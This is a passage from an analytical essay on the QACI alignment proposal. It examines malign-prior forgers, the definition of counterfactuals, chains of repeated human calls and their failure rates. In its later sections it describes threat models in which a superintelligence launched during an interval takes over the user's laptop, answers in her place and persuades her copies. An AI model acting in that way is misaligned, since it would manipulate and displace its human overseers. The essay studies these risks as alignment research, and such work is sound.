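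The observation blobs hold up better against blind guessing because they are not random. Suppose that μ1 is a text of eight billion bits that an ideal compressor would reduce to two billion. A civilisation that guesses bits blindly produces this text in 2^(−8,000,000,000) of its branches. In a world where people write encyclopedias, the share is much larger, very roughly 2^(−2,000,000,000). This favours our world over the blind guesser by a factor of 2^6,000,000,000. QACI needs both kinds of blob, since the random one protects against masks and the structured one against blind guessing. Leake also suspects that observations which fetch pages from the internet on request might make brute-force forgery harder. That seems plausible to the extent that the forger would have to reproduce a much larger body of connected records.

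A patient forger can get around this too by simulating whole histories like ours, letting the simulated people write their encyclopedias, and copying the results. Its texts would then match μ1 about as often as real histories do. This possibility is the subject of an older debate about the universal prior.

### Is the universal prior malign?

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out an argument that originated with Christiano. Suppose we use the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, to predict what a person will type next. One program that makes the prediction simulates our universe from the start and picks out the keyboard. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have simulated ours and display what the person types in some prominent place. The second program may be shorter if the other universe has simpler laws and the prominent place is easier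 to specify than the keyboard. The other universe's inhabitants then control the prediction. If they care about what happens in universes like ours, they can predict accurately until an important decision comes up and then change the output to suit themselves. The program doesn't have to include this plan, because agents with goals would arrive at it on their own.

Xu guesses that a universe capable of producing such agents takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify, based on the very short programs that run Conway's Game of Life. The agents can also concentrate on the cases that matter to them. If they consider only one in a million to one in a billion versions of the prior, and only one in a thousand decisions, they gain a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits.

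The cases in this literature closely resemble QACI. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people using the prior to predict what somebody will say after thinking for a year in a sealed room. Xu also discusses a desperate measure suggested by Christiano, in which humanity uses the prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Xu expects that function to represent the values of some simulated universe, perhaps with a share for human values if the civilisations involved trade with one another.

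Christiano made the comparison with stored data explicit in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. To read a dataset from a hard drive on an old planet, a program has to pick out the magnetisation of one fast-moving piece of matter. A civilisation that understands its own physics could arrange matter in star-sized clumps, or control the most energetic events in its universe, and a much simpler program could read those. Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants of a computed world can't observe how the computer produces its output. If they know nothing about the output rule, intelligence and effort don't help them guess it. Christiano replied that they don't need to guess a single rule, because they can ignore the rules they can't control and act on many of the others at once. Cohen's objection is weaker against QACI, because Loc adds up every program that reads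 the blob, so there is no single hidden rule to guess. The objection still partly applies, since the inhabitants can't see how their world is laid out on the tape.

Another reply, from nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), is that nothing inside a computable universe can calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. Taken literally, this means no such being can search for the places where somebody uses the prior. This seems right about exact calculation, but a forger who wants to exploit QACI only needs to know that short, fast reading programs get more weight, and to build a forgery that such programs can read.

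Xu considers several defences. One is a prior that penalises running time, which should count against universes that need a long history before anyone can forge anything. QACI's time weights already do this, though gently. If a forger's universe takes 10^20 times as many steps as ours, its weight falls by a factor of 10^40, but a description 67 bits shorter makes up for that. Xu also suggests using very precise historical data to choose the universal machine, so that outsiders can't tell which version of the prior to target. Leake and Persson have not chosen a machine, so a team could pick one at random from a list of reasonable candidates. Forgers would then lose the advantage of targeting a particular machine, unless they could simulate our history precisely enough to include the draw.

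Xu argues that forgers with different aims may not cancel each other out, because the simplest universe may have most of the influence by itself, and forgers in several equal universes could take turns at random or form an alliance.

In 2025, Cole Wyeth, who had earlier written a rebuttal of the argument, published *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth was persuaded because the universal prior doesn't assume that a predictor is part of the world. Under this prior, the data might come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so specifying an inhabited planet takes extra bits. A hypothesis about a universe full of agents who simulate decision-makers avoids most of those extra bits. Kosoy had made a related argument in a review of Xu's post, that the problem arises for any agent whose hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs, because such hypotheses need "bridge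 rules" that connect the world to the data, and the malign ones have simpler rules. QACI's hypotheses are about the whole world, but the program that reads the file out of a world-state is effectively a bridge rule, so QACI has the same problem.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The hostile universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly early, and have inhabitants with vast computing power to spare who care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that such a universe exists also loses weight over time, since each important moment that passes without interference is evidence against it. This last point doesn't help QACI, because the formula uses a fixed set of observations. A forger can reproduce all of them faithfully and cheat only in the reply to the counterfactual question, which no observation tests.

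QACI has an advantage that the debate doesn't cover. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argues that a hostile civilisation could run a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the original, so that together they outweigh it. A trillion copies need addresses about 40 bits longer than a single copy would. Under the universal prior, each copy therefore loses a factor of 2^40, which having 2^40 copies exactly offsets. QACI squares the penalty, so each copy loses a factor of 4^40, and all of them together get only 2^(−40) of the weight of one copy in the simplest place. Making many copies is therefore mostly wasted effort. The real danger is a single copy in a very simple location, and no argument so far shows that the original on Cindy's laptop would outweigh it. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject since 2018, and they do not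 agree.

### Bargaining with forgers

If forged functions can't be kept out, the formula might at least limit what they achieve. Leake and Persson might replace the weighted average with Rose, a bargaining rule from the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. A bargaining rule takes weighted scoring functions and returns a compromise between them. Such rules usually invite threats. A forger that wants a tenth of the galaxies could submit a function that also gives a high score to ruining the Earth. Even if the forger has no interest in that outcome, an ordinary compromise would give it something it does want in exchange for sparing the Earth. Rose is supposed to make this tactic less effective.

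That would be an improvement, particularly against a forger with a small share of the weight. But Rose takes the weights as given, and a forger with 99% of the weight doesn't need threats. Leake and Persson describe the choice as tentative, and they don't say what happens if no agreement is reached. Any account of a threat has to compare that outcome with the outcome of the threat.

Another possibility is to go back to a utility function over worlds. An AI considering the hypothesis that it is in a hijacked simulation might then notice that its output makes little difference there. A world that turns out the same whatever the AI does adds the same amount to every action's expected utility, so it doesn't affect which action the AI chooses. Leake and Persson raise this idea but don't see how, or even whether, it would help. It would probably deal with simulators who switch off the simulation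 as soon as the AI has acted, but a forger could respond by building a world in which the output matters a great deal.

Leake's remaining hope is that the people in the intervals will find a decision theory that handles adversaries. Cindy's function might, for example, make no concessions to forgers, so that a civilisation able to predict this would have no reason to attempt a forgery. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter similarly suggests that malign priors are more a problem of decision theory than of belief. Another replies that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can use any decision theory to choose an action, and that those beliefs come from the prior. The reply applies even more strongly to QACI, because the formula sets the weight of each location before it evaluates any answer. If forged locations have 99.9% of the weight, even the best decision theory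 Cindy could devise would control only the remaining 0.1%.

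## Is "the answer that would have been given" well defined?

Suppose that no forger interferes and that Loc gives nearly all its weight to the file on Cindy's laptop. The score then depends on what she would have replied to q′, and it isn't obvious that there is a fact about this.

### Demski's objection

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, asked in the discussion under the story of Cindy how Leake dealt with the "under-definedness" of counterfactuals. If counterfactuals are strange, the scheme probably does something strange, because a chain of calls has to condition on stranger and stranger ones.

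Leake replied that the counterfactuals might be wrong but would not be under-defined. The formula could find the file in the wrong place, or insert the question in an unintended way, but it would still have a value. The AI might at first guess this value badly, but Leake treated that as a separate problem. Demski answered that the worry was about bad mathematics, not about an AI guessing poorly at correct mathematics.

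Demski thinks an AI should reason about counterfactuals the way it believes people would want it to, just as its prior and values should approximate the ones people would endorse. For QACI, this would mean staying uncertain about which counterfactuals to use instead of assuming one definition is correct. Demski admitted that managing this uncertainty raises complex questions. Leake thought the scheme needed only accuracy, and that building human intentions into this part of the reasoning would be difficult and plausibly unnecessary.

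Leake is right that a complete formula has a value, but that value can be definite and still answer the wrong question. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* gives an electronics example with two versions, one in which a voltage across a resistor causes a current and one in which the current causes the voltage. With suitable settings, the two behave identically and differ only in what would happen if somebody changed something. A full record of Cindy's week could similarly leave open what she would have written if the file had been different. QACI also has the laws of each universe, which determine what follows once someone fully specifies an altered world-state. The dispute is then about which altered state counts as "the file had been different", which accuracy can't settle.

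The worry that later calls require ever stranger counterfactuals seems less serious. Every call inserts its question into the same world-state through the same γq, so the thousandth call differs from the first only in its text and departs no further from physics.

QACI could also easily adopt part of Demski's suggestion. Loc already spreads its weight over many ways of replacing the file, although the weights depend on program length, running time and the other factors, not on human judgement. Cindy's reply can contain any mathematics, so she could define later calls with a better theory of counterfactuals, or with a weighted mixture of several. The first call, however, has to use whatever definition the designers chose, because nobody has asked Cindy yet.

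### Miracles, surgery and branches

In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the starting conditions determine everything that happens, so the file could have been different only if the laws had failed somewhere or the starting conditions had been different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes this dilemma and the main responses to it.

Most philosophers follow David Lewis and allow the laws of nature to be broken. On Lewis's account, a claim about what would have happened is true if it holds in the nearest possible worlds where the supposition is true. The nearest world in which Cindy's file held a question has the same history as ours until shortly before the file appeared. Then a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws, makes the camera's sensor record something else, after which the laws hold again. This is close to what most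 people would mean by the supposition, but the formula would need a measure of how near two worlds are.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the miracle with surgery on a causal model, which is a set of equations that each determine one quantity from its causes. To suppose that the file was different, we replace the equation that determines the file with the new value and leave every other equation alone. Surgery gives an exact answer, but we have to choose which equation to replace. Changing the sensor's readings, changing the copy in memory and changing the copy on the disk are three different operations.

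The opposite approach keeps the laws and lets the past differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this backtracking, and a small example shows that it can change the answer. Three quantities obey these equations, where each *U* is a background value from outside the model:

X = *U*x

Y = X + *U*y

Z = X + Y + *U*z

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values are 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? Surgery sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking changes the background values so that Y equals 3. If only *U*y changes, to 2, Z is again 3. If only X changes, to 2, Z is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If X and *U*y both change to 1.5, Z is 3.5.

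The answers differ because X affects both Y and Z. Let Y be the contents of the file and Z be Cindy's reply. If a colleague had written the file, X could be the state of the project that week, which influences both the colleague and Cindy. Supposing that the file was different might then mean supposing that the project was in a different state. A noise generator removes this link because Y depends only on *U*y. A file with the value 3 then means only that *U*y was 3, so there is no reason to change X, and every approach gives Z = 3. This is a good reason to use a random file, in addition to its being easy to find.

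Leake suggested a third way to understand the replacement when the file is made from quantum noise. In the many-worlds interpretation, the generator produces every possible string in some branch, so inserting q′ might mean finding the branch where it produced q′. This avoids the dilemma because the same starting state and laws lead to both files. Leake contrasted such a file with something more deterministic, such as the AI's code, for which no similar branch is available.

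But the generator must be able to produce the question. A 256-bit seed can yield only 2^256 different files, and a sentence followed by almost a billion spaces is almost certainly not one of them. Raw camera noise may have a related problem. If each byte records the brightness of one pixel, a long run of spaces requires nearly every pixel to have the same brightness, which is much less likely than a typical file of noise. Processing the noise to make all strings about equally likely would fix this.

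### Why two different states share no past

SimilarPasts, the shared-past factor in Loc, resembles Lewis's nearness. In deterministic, reversible physics, however, the original and altered world-states have no past in common.

Suppose that the world-state is a number from 0 to 7, and that each step adds 2, wrapping around after 7 as a clock does after 12. A universe that starts at 1 passes through 3 and reaches 5. If we change the 5 to a 4 and run the steps backwards, we get 2 and then 0. The two histories differ at every step, because if they had ever been in the same state at the same time, the rule would have taken both to the same present. Reversibility also means that each state has exactly one predecessor, so the 4 has a complete past of its own with a different starting state, and it never occurs in the universe that began at 1.

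Changing one bit on Cindy's laptop has the same effect, and turning noise into a question followed by spaces changes about four billion bits. In a deterministic universe, the original file is therefore normally the only one of the 2^*n* possible replacements that gives SimilarPasts a positive value. The factor multiplies the weight by about 2^(−*n*). If the programs put the original file back correctly, the factor does not depend on what they do when they insert a question, such as whether they leave Cindy at her desk or remove her.

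With branching, however, the branch with q and the branch with q′ share a single history until the noise occurs, so they can have almost all of their past in common.

### Does the answer have to descend from the question?

After the replacement, the formula searches the future of γq(q′) for a signed answer. Leake and Persson explain that the sketched function Ω→α finds paths from the starting state α to the first state, "and then longer paths" from α to the second. These longer paths need not pass through the first state. The reading below is of this sketch and does not apply to every possible version of QACI.

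Take a universe with a one-bit file. At step 1, a quantum event writes either noise or a question, and each outcome has a share of 1/2. At step 2, Cindy has replied to whichever she saw. The masses in the future of the question state are:

| State at step 2 | Sketched formula | Formula that follows descent |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the question | *c* · *w*(1)² · 1/2 · 1/2 | *c* · *w*(1)² · 1/2 · 1 |
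| Reply to the noise | *c* · *w*(1)² · 1/2 · 1/2 | 0 |

The sketch gives the two replies equal mass. In general, the only facts it uses about the first state are when the universe reaches it and with what share. If two different questions appear at the same step with the same share, the sketch gives them identical futures. The formula orders the states in time, but it doesn't trace the consequences of the question.

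The signature is therefore the main link between the answer and q′, though the time weighting and the location prior also help slightly. None of these requires q′ to have appeared in Cindy's file. A reply to q′ that someone signs for another reason also counts, even in a branch where the generator produced ordinary noise.

Such people would greatly outnumber the intended Cindys. Suppose somebody signs a reply to the opening question as a rehearsal or a joke in one branch in a trillion. The generator produces that question in one branch in 2^8,000,000,000. If the branches have equal shares and the replies are equally easy to find, almost all the weight goes to the rehearsals and jokes. Later questions contain notes that nobody outside a call has written, which reduces the problem only partly. If the notes contain 10,000 bits of information, someone types exactly the same notes in very roughly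 one branch in 2^10,000, far more often than a noise generator produces them.

If most of these replies come from Cindy taking a rehearsal seriously, they may closely resemble what the formula was meant to find, so the result need not be bad. But the answer then comes from whoever had a reason to sign a reply, and the counterfactual that Leake and Persson describe has almost no effect on it.

The repair is simple. A world-state in the sketch contains everything needed to restart the machine from that point. The function could then be:

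Ω→α(ω₁)(ω₂) = *c* · Σ over *n*₁, *n*₂ of *w*(*n*₁) · *w*(*n*₂) · *s*(*n*₁, ω₁) · *s*′(*n*₂, ω₁, ω₂)

Here *s*′ is the share of ω₂ after the machine runs for *n*₂ steps from ω₁. This version gives the right-hand column of the table. It still assigns no future to a state that the universe never reaches, because *s*(*n*₁, ω₁) is zero at every step. Under either version, a call made from such a state returns no answers, and the location adds nothing to the score. The formula therefore allows only the branch reading. To allow surgery as well, the designers would have to remove the factor *s*(*n*₁, ω₁) and let the machine start from states that the universe doesn't contain.

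The same flaw affects SimilarPasts, which uses Ω→α to determine what counts as a past. As sketched, Ω→α counts every earlier state as part of every later state's past, so SimilarPasts depends only on the shares and dates of the two states it compares. It can't distinguish a branch that split from ours during the webcam recording from one of equal share in which the Earth never formed. With the repaired function, it would measure how similar the two states' pasts are.

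SimilarPasts also changes the comparison between Cindy's file and a mask. The margin of 2^(*n*−2*A*) for a file made from quantum noise, where *A* is the length of the honest address, did not include its effect. Cindy's branch has a share of 2^(−*n*), which Loc counts once in the time weighting. SimilarPasts then multiplies the shares of the original and altered states, which contributes another factor of 2^(−2*n*). A mask over a blank region, read just before the noise occurs, gets a factor of 4^(−*n*) for its length and 2^(−*n*) because only one of its replacements is a state that occurs. Both totals are 2^(−3*n*), so the length of the file cancels out and the location with the shorter address, probably the mask, gets more weight.

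A mask whose altered state never occurs would still contribute nothing to the score. But in a quantum universe many arrangements probably have a tiny share rather than none, and the rescaling of answers would give those masks their full influence. Dividing SimilarPasts by its value for the original state compared with itself would restore a margin that grows with the size of the file.

### Changing one copy and not the others

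By the time the formula looks for the file, the file has already affected other parts of Cindy's laptop. A webcam needs many frames to produce a gigabyte of noise, so the laptop has copied the early frames before the last one arrives. Parts of the file may remain in working memory, and the operating system may have recorded a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents and used to detect later damage.

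Even a single copy contains more than the file's own bits, because a solid-state drive also stores check bits to correct small errors. If *g* rewrites the data but not the check bits, the drive finds billions of errors it can't correct, and Cindy sees an error message instead of the question. The pair of programs still passes the round trip, because *f* reads the data bits directly and recovers whatever *g* wrote. This pair is also shorter than one that handles the drive's error correction, so the simplicity weighting favours it.

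SimilarPasts counteracts this preference. In a branch where the generator really produced q′, the drive calculated the check bits from q′, and all other copies and checksums match q′ too. A state with the new data and the old check bits practically never occurs. Suppose one pair of programs always produces a state from a real branch, while another does so only when it puts the original file back. If all the branches have equal shares, the first pair's average is 2^*n* times as high. That offsets *n*/2 extra bits of program text, or four billion bits for Cindy's file, far more than a description of the drive should need.

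A real branch is difficult to match because the match has to be exact. Traces of the original noise remain in the camera's electronics, in the heat of the processor and eventually in the air of the room. The first pair has to remove all these traces when it takes the world apart and replace them with the corresponding traces of q′. Programs could do this by simulating how the laptop would react to each possible file. This needs little text beyond the laws of physics and the laptop's design, but a lot of running time. It is an open question whether such programs would outweigh clumsier ones.

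Cindy doesn't need such an exact match. A trace of the old noise left in the camera does no harm if the text editor loads q′ and nothing else she notices depends on that noise. The team could make this more likely by writing the noise to the disk without displaying it, clearing the laptop's memory and then opening the file. Editing that one copy and its check bits would give a believable week in which Cindy reads the question. Oddly, SimilarPasts gives almost no weight to a replacement that is good enough for every practical purpose. A measure that compared only the parts of the world that could affect Cindy would suit the scheme better, but someone would have to define those parts.

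### What Cindy learns from the question

The procedure in Leake's dialogue relies on the user noticing that she is in the counterfactual. She reads the file as soon as the computer has generated it and writes a real answer if the file doesn't look random. The formula is therefore defined by what a person would say with good reason to think that her reply will direct an AI, not by what an unsuspecting person would say in an ordinary week.

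Finding a sentence in the file doesn't prove to Cindy that she is in the counterfactual. A colleague's joke, a break-in or a software fault could also have put it there, and each is vastly more probable than a noise generator producing a sentence by chance. If she treats her situation as an ordinary event in an ordinary world, she should conclude that somebody replaced the file, and she might then call the security team or write a careless reply. But a careless answer in the counterfactual could ruin the AI's goal, while a serious answer to a joke loses her a week. She should therefore answer seriously without waiting to be sure, and the team can agree on this rule before the generator runs.

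One character in the dialogue fears that the user could go mad on realising that she exists only inside an AI's hypothesis. Another replies that some people understand the idea well enough to act correctly anyway, and claims to be one of them. In this character's view, such a person should try to benefit the more real world in which she is being considered, usually by cooperating with what seems to be the purpose of considering her. This reply depends on selecting the user carefully, and the dialogue offers no evidence for it beyond the character's own confidence.

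The team could get some evidence from a drill in which a candidate finds an unexpected question in a supposedly random file. The drill's question would need different wording from the real opening question, so that the drill doesn't leave behind a valid signed answer. Afterwards, the candidate would have more reason to suspect another drill when the real question appears.

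## How do repeated calls become a long deliberation, and where can it break?

Even if the formula finds the right file and the right reply, Cindy can't finish the job in one week, so her reply will normally contain another call, which gives her notes to another version of Cindy on the same morning.

### Passing notes

Let Ask(*t*) stand for the value of Cindy's reply when her file contains the text *t*. In the dialogue, Leake takes this to be the reply with the most mass among those that evaluate to the right kind of object. A chain of three calls could go like this:

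| Call | Text in the file | Cindy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the opening question | Ask(*n*₁), where *n*₁ is her first set of notes |
| 2 | *n*₁ | Ask(*n*₂), where *n*₂ is an improved set |
| 3 | *n*₂ | a scoring function *u* |

The value of the whole chain is the last reply:

Ask(opening question) = Ask(*n*₁) = Ask(*n*₂) = *u*

The chain has no preset length, because each Cindy decides whether to finish or pass the work on. At a week per call, a million calls add up to about 19,000 years of work.

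Ask is shorthand for a call that reuses the blob location γq. Leake and Persson pass γq to Cindy's function so that search errors don't build up. A new search could also start the second call from a backup copy of the file, in which case nobody would read her notes. Because γq stays fixed, Cindy can assume that whoever reads her notes is in the same room, with the same knowledge and in the same mood as she was before she opened the file.

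An expression that leads to further calls may have no value. If every Cindy improves the notes and passes them on, the chain never ends and never produces a scoring function. A reply of "Ask(*t*) + 1" to the question *t* would have no value either, much like the liar paradox. A countdown would prevent both problems. Each call would carry a number, any call in its reply would have to carry a smaller one, and a call numbered 0 would have to return a finished object.

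A critic of the scheme suggested numbering the calls with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω, and a call numbered ω could lead to a call with any finite number. The first Cindy could then think about the problem before choosing a limit of a thousand or a trillion calls, and the chain would still be certain to end.

A reply can also combine several calls. Suppose that Cindy wants two independent attempts at a hard question and then a comparison. She writes three sets of instructions, *a*, *b* and *c*, and replies:

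Ask(*c* + Ask(*a*) + Ask(*b*))

The plus sign joins texts. The Cindys who find *a* and *b* each return a report, which the rules allow because a text is also a mathematical object. Another Cindy finds *c* followed by both reports and returns a scoring function. Leake imagines giant acyclic graphs of such calls, in which no call depends on its own result. For example, fifty chains could each start from a different prompt, and a final chain could compare their results.

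### Mathematics that nobody could compute

The formula only needs Cindy's expression to have a value, and nobody has to be able to calculate it. She could therefore reply:

Ask(*n* + the shortest proof of theorem T with at most a million symbols, or "none")

With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 10^2,000,000 texts to check, more than any computer will ever check. The expression still has a definite value, so the next Cindy opens her file and finds either the proof or the word "none". If the formal language is rich enough, she can ask whether a given program ever stops, a question that no program can answer in every case. Leake calls this giving the user a mathematical oracle. The oracle resembles the unlimited computer in Christiano's 2012 proposal, except that Cindy never sees a result in the week she asks for it.

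The oracle can also do a great deal of work. An expression might specify a virtual institute whose researchers work for a century, and evaluate to their final report. This partly answers the doubt that Cindy would ever solve the problem, however many weeks she had. If she can write an exact test for a good solution, the oracle can find one by trying every text.

Writing the test is the difficulty, and a careless one would be dangerous. Cindy can ask in a single line for the text that she herself would rate most highly:

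the text *t* with the highest value of Ask("rate this proposal: " + *t*)

Among all possible texts, the winner would probably be the one that most distorted her judgement during the week she spent reading it, rather than the best proposal. QACI puts the interval in the past so that the AI can't manipulate the user, but this line would expose her to manipulation even with no AI involved. Asking for proofs is much safer, because a simple program can check every step. Leake doesn't discuss rules for using the oracle, but the team would need to agree on some before the random file exists.

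### People who consult copies of themselves

One reader called QACI a minor variation on HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an earlier idea of Christiano's. In HCH, a person receives a question and has a machine that answers smaller questions. The machine gives the answers that another copy of the person would give with the same kind of machine to help. If the question is whether a city should build a bridge, the person could ask separate questions about traffic, cost and geology, and the copy dealing with cost could ask about the price of steel.

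Both schemes have the same basic weakness. Each participant starts afresh and knows only what the others have written down, so the schemes depend on people being able to do difficult thinking in short pieces.

But an HCH participant can ask a question, wait for the answer and continue with everything else still in mind, whereas Cindy has to end her week to get an answer from another call. A different Cindy then combines the answers with whatever notes the first Cindy left, and any intuitions the first Cindy never managed to put into words are lost.

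HCH is also usually treated as something for a training process to approximate. Developers collect many examples of people answering questions with help from a model, train the next model to imitate them, and repeat. QACI needs no such examples because its formula refers to a single interval that ends before the AI starts. Asked why QACI didn't use HCH or something similar, Leake replied that QACI's setup involves no AI at all and could have been explained before the industrial revolution as a way of sending messages to one's past self at a fixed moment.

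### Which of Cindy's replies counts?

In a universe that branches, a call has many replies. Suppose a serious set of notes contains 10,000 bits of detail that could easily have turned out differently. Each exact version then has only about 2^(−10,000) of the mass. Suppose also that in one branch in a billion, Cindy gives up and sends a short standard reply, such as a scoring function that gives every action 0.5. Because the text is the same each time, this reply has a mass of about 2^(−30), far more than any single version of her notes. A rule that keeps only the valid reply with the most mass would therefore keep the standard reply.

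The dialogue uses this rule only as an illustration, and the published formula avoids it in the opening call by keeping the whole list of replies. Cindy should do the same in her own expressions. She can rescale the masses of the valid replies to sum to 1, multiply each mass by the scoring function that reply leads to, and add up the results. The outcome of a long chain is then a weighted mixture of very many histories. If the failure rate is 0.1% per call, 0.1% of the remaining weight goes wrong at each step.

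### Accidents

Readers have pointed out that over a million weeks, there will be one in which a truck hits Cindy while she is out walking. In another week she will spill coffee on the keyboard, and the formula might process the garbled text as mathematics. The coffee is the smaller problem, because a reply counts only if someone signs it and it evaluates to an object of the right kind.

Let *p* be the chance that a call fails. A chain of *k* calls succeeds if none of them does:

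chance of success = (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If three Cindys work on each step and the majority prevails, a step fails only when at least two of them do:

failure of a step = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003

A thousand steps then succeed with a chance of about 99.7%. Longer chains need more copies:

| Copies per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
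|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99% |

Extra copies are easy to add to the formula, since nobody has to live through the weeks before the AI starts. Leake has suggested giving a thousand copies of Cindy slightly different versions of each question and filtering out garbled or missing replies automatically. In a universe without branching, the same text would lead to exactly the same accident every time, but changing a few words is enough to alter when she gets up from her desk, and so whether the truck hits her.

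If a failed call returns nothing, a retry is enough. Cindy can write an expression that means "use Ask(*n*), or if it has no valid reply, use Ask('second attempt: ' + *n*)". If all failures are of this kind and independent, allowing a second attempt reduces a failure rate of 0.001 to 0.000001. The expression must also set a minimum mass for a reply to count as valid, because Loc gives even accidental texts a tiny weight.

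A wrong reply that looks right is harder to deal with. A mechanical vote works only if the replies can match, as yes-or-no answers can. Three sets of notes never will, so each of the three Cindys in the next step would have to read and judge all three sets. The step succeeds if at least two of the Cindys judge well. At the end, the formula can combine three scoring functions by taking the middle score for each action, so a single bad function can't move the result outside the range of the other two. For example, if two careful Cindys give an action 0.5 and 0.6 and a confused one gives it 1, the result is 0.6.

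### Failures that all the copies share

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is very optimistic because they are the same person on the same morning, often reading nearly the same text.

Suppose a tenth of the failures have a common cause, such as an ambiguous sentence that every reader misunderstands. At each step, there is then a 0.0001 chance that all the copies fail together and a 0.0009 chance that any given copy fails independently. With three copies, the chance that all of a thousand steps succeed falls from 99.7% to about 90%. With a thousand copies it is still about 90%, because voting can't correct shared failures, and the chance of avoiding them for a thousand steps is 0.9999^1000, or 0.905.

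Some causes of error affect every call in the graph. If there is a 5% chance that Cindy has a moral blind spot she would never discover from her own notes, no number of calls can raise the chance of a good result above 95%. Adding different users would help more than adding copies of the same user, as long as their blind spots differ.

One of the characters in Leake's dialogue raises another kind of failure, in which ideas spread through the graph because they are catchy. The reply in the dialogue is redundancy, which suits accidents but can make this problem worse. Suppose that every Cindy reads three earlier reports, and that an idea is so attractive that she adopts it if even one of them contains it. If a share *x* of the reports in one layer contain the idea, the share in the next layer is:

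1 − (1 − *x*)³

If 0.1% of reports contain an attractive error, the share rises to 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.7%, 7.8%, 22%, 52% and 89%, and after eight layers almost every report contains it. In the same graph, an ordinary mistake that she rejects unless two reports agree on it would fall from 0.1% to 0.0003% in a single layer.

When a reader raised this worry separately, Leake admitted having no answer except that the problem seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. A partial defence would be to keep some chains isolated from the rest until late in the process, since they may not arrive at an idea that is convincing only because everyone has been reading about it. But the chains may all find the idea independently if it appeals to something in Cindy's character.

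### Remembering only what fits into a week

Some readers worried that Cindy loses her memory after every call and can keep only what fits in the file. Another replied that a gigabyte holds a lot of text, about a billion letters. The file's size limit matters less than the limit on how much Cindy can read.

In Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the estimate for the information throughput of a human being is about 10 bits per second. If Cindy spends 15 hours of her week reading, she can take in roughly:

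10 × 15 × 3,600 = 540,000 bits

English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so this is about 90,000 words, or one book. Her reply can hold more than ten thousand times as much. If she has to compare three reports, each can be only a third of a book long.

The rest of the file can still be useful as a searchable archive of earlier work, or it might hold software that checks arguments or finds relevant notes, which the Cindys improve from week to week. But the 19,000 years of work would still be a million separate weeks, each worked by a newcomer. The Cindys couldn't contribute to a subject that first takes two years of study unless someone could divide it into parts that a newcomer can master in a few days.

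Longer intervals would reduce this problem, and the formula sets no fixed limit on them. One reader suggested that the whole alignment community working for six months would be more likely to succeed than one person working for a few hours, though this would worsen other problems. The most serious is that a longer interval gives other people more time to build a dangerous AI.

### An AI launched inside an interval

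While Cindy thinks, other companies in her world may be close to building a superintelligence, and one of them might launch it before she replies. If that AI worked out that it was in one of QACI's intervals, it could take control of her laptop and answer in her place. The time weighting would favour the AI's answer if it came first. The list of open problems at the end of Leake's dialogue includes making the intervals resistant to this.

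The original week gives some reassurance that a call won't end in disaster, because the team starts its own AI only after that week has ended without one, and every call begins from almost the same state. Anything already settled when the week began, such as another company's plan to launch three days later, would have shown up in the original week too. The remaining risk comes from later chance events and from Cindy acting differently once she has seen a question.

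Even a small risk adds up over a long deliberation. If each week has a one-in-a-million chance of such a launch, a million week-long calls have about a 63% chance of including at least one. Shorter intervals don't help if the deliberation needs the same total time, such as seven million one-day calls instead.

Three copies are an excellent defence against one bad vote, but the next Cindy has to read the AI's answer, and a superintelligence could write notes that persuade her to ignore the other two reports and pass its message on. Leake suggested that a thousand Cindys checking one another might help, then conceded that the AI could probably manipulate them too. Passing on only short answers in a fixed format would leave less room for both manipulation and Cindy's own ideas.

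An earlier date for the interval seems better. The random file doesn't depend on the AI's code, so a team could generate it and complete the interval years before its AI was ready, when nobody else was close to building a superintelligence. The user would know less about AI, but the oracle and the later calls could partly make up for that. A team that has waited until superintelligence is close no longer has this option.

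### One person deciding for everyone

Even if the chain works as intended, its result depends on who Cindy is. One critic asked whether Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, and Mao Zedong lacked good values, or had good values but made terrible mistakes that more thought would have prevented. QACI would need to deal with both possibilities. Another commenter was 60% confident that almost everyone, including these two, would reach nearly the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. The critic replied that even their own extrapolated values didn't seem safe to maximise. They argued that a person who suddenly gains control of the universe may have different values from the same person in ordinary society, and that the young, idealistic Mao should not have trusted his later self.

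QACI offers some protection against that kind of change, because no Cindy has power for more than a week. The notes may drift, but every reader has the values Cindy had on the first morning and can reject a conclusion that would have appalled her then. This check also blocks moral progress that requires years of experience, because a conclusion Cindy could accept only after living with it for a decade will look wrong to a Cindy who has considered it for two days.

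This makes the worry about locked-in values more precise, although Cindy is free to give authority back. Leake has pointed out that Cindy's scoring function could favour building an assistant that takes correction from living people and helps them find a better scheme. That would lock in very little, but Cindy would still be the one deciding whether to do it.

A commenter, Marcello, raised an older objection to extrapolated volition in response to Yudkowsky's writing on ethics. The arguments a person comes to trust may depend on their mood when they heard them, so the same person could reach different values by different routes. QACI makes this testable within the deliberation. In half the chains, Cindy could read argument A before argument B, and in the other half she could read B first. If the chains disagreed, a later Cindy would know that the order had affected the result. She would still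 have to decide what to do about it, and agreement between the chains wouldn't show that their answer was right.

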